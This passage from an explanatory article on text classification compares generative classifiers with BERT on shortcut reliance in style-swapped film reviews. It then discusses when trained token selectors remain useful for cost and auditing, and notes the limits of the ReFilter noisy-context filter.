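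Kasa and colleagues provide better evidence. They rewrote 90% of positive film reviews in Gen Z slang and 90% of negative ones in Shakespearean English. When the styles no longer matched the labels, the generative model's worst-group accuracy was near zero, compared with about 27% for BERT. The generative model was also worse in simulations with networks of nearly equal size. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, generative models did better only when the relevant feature was very consistent within each class. Generative classification therefore does not always prevent reliance on shortcuts.

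### Where a trained selector is still useful

Cost is the simplest reason to keep using a learned token selector. A company that sorts millions of reviews into a few fixed categories can run a small encoder far more cheaply than a large language model, and the selector adds little to that cost.

An auditor may also need to know that a classifier did not use an applicant's name or a sentence about someone's religion. A language model's list of quoted words can't establish this. A possible workaround is to send only the quoted words to the model in a fresh session and use its answer as the prediction. This has the same guarantee and the same limits as a select-then-predict model, but needs no trained selector.

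The case for filtering noisy context is less settled. ReFilter needs access to a model's internal vectors, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface. The largest model in its tests had 14 billion parameters, so those tests can't show whether a current frontier model would benefit from a learned gate.
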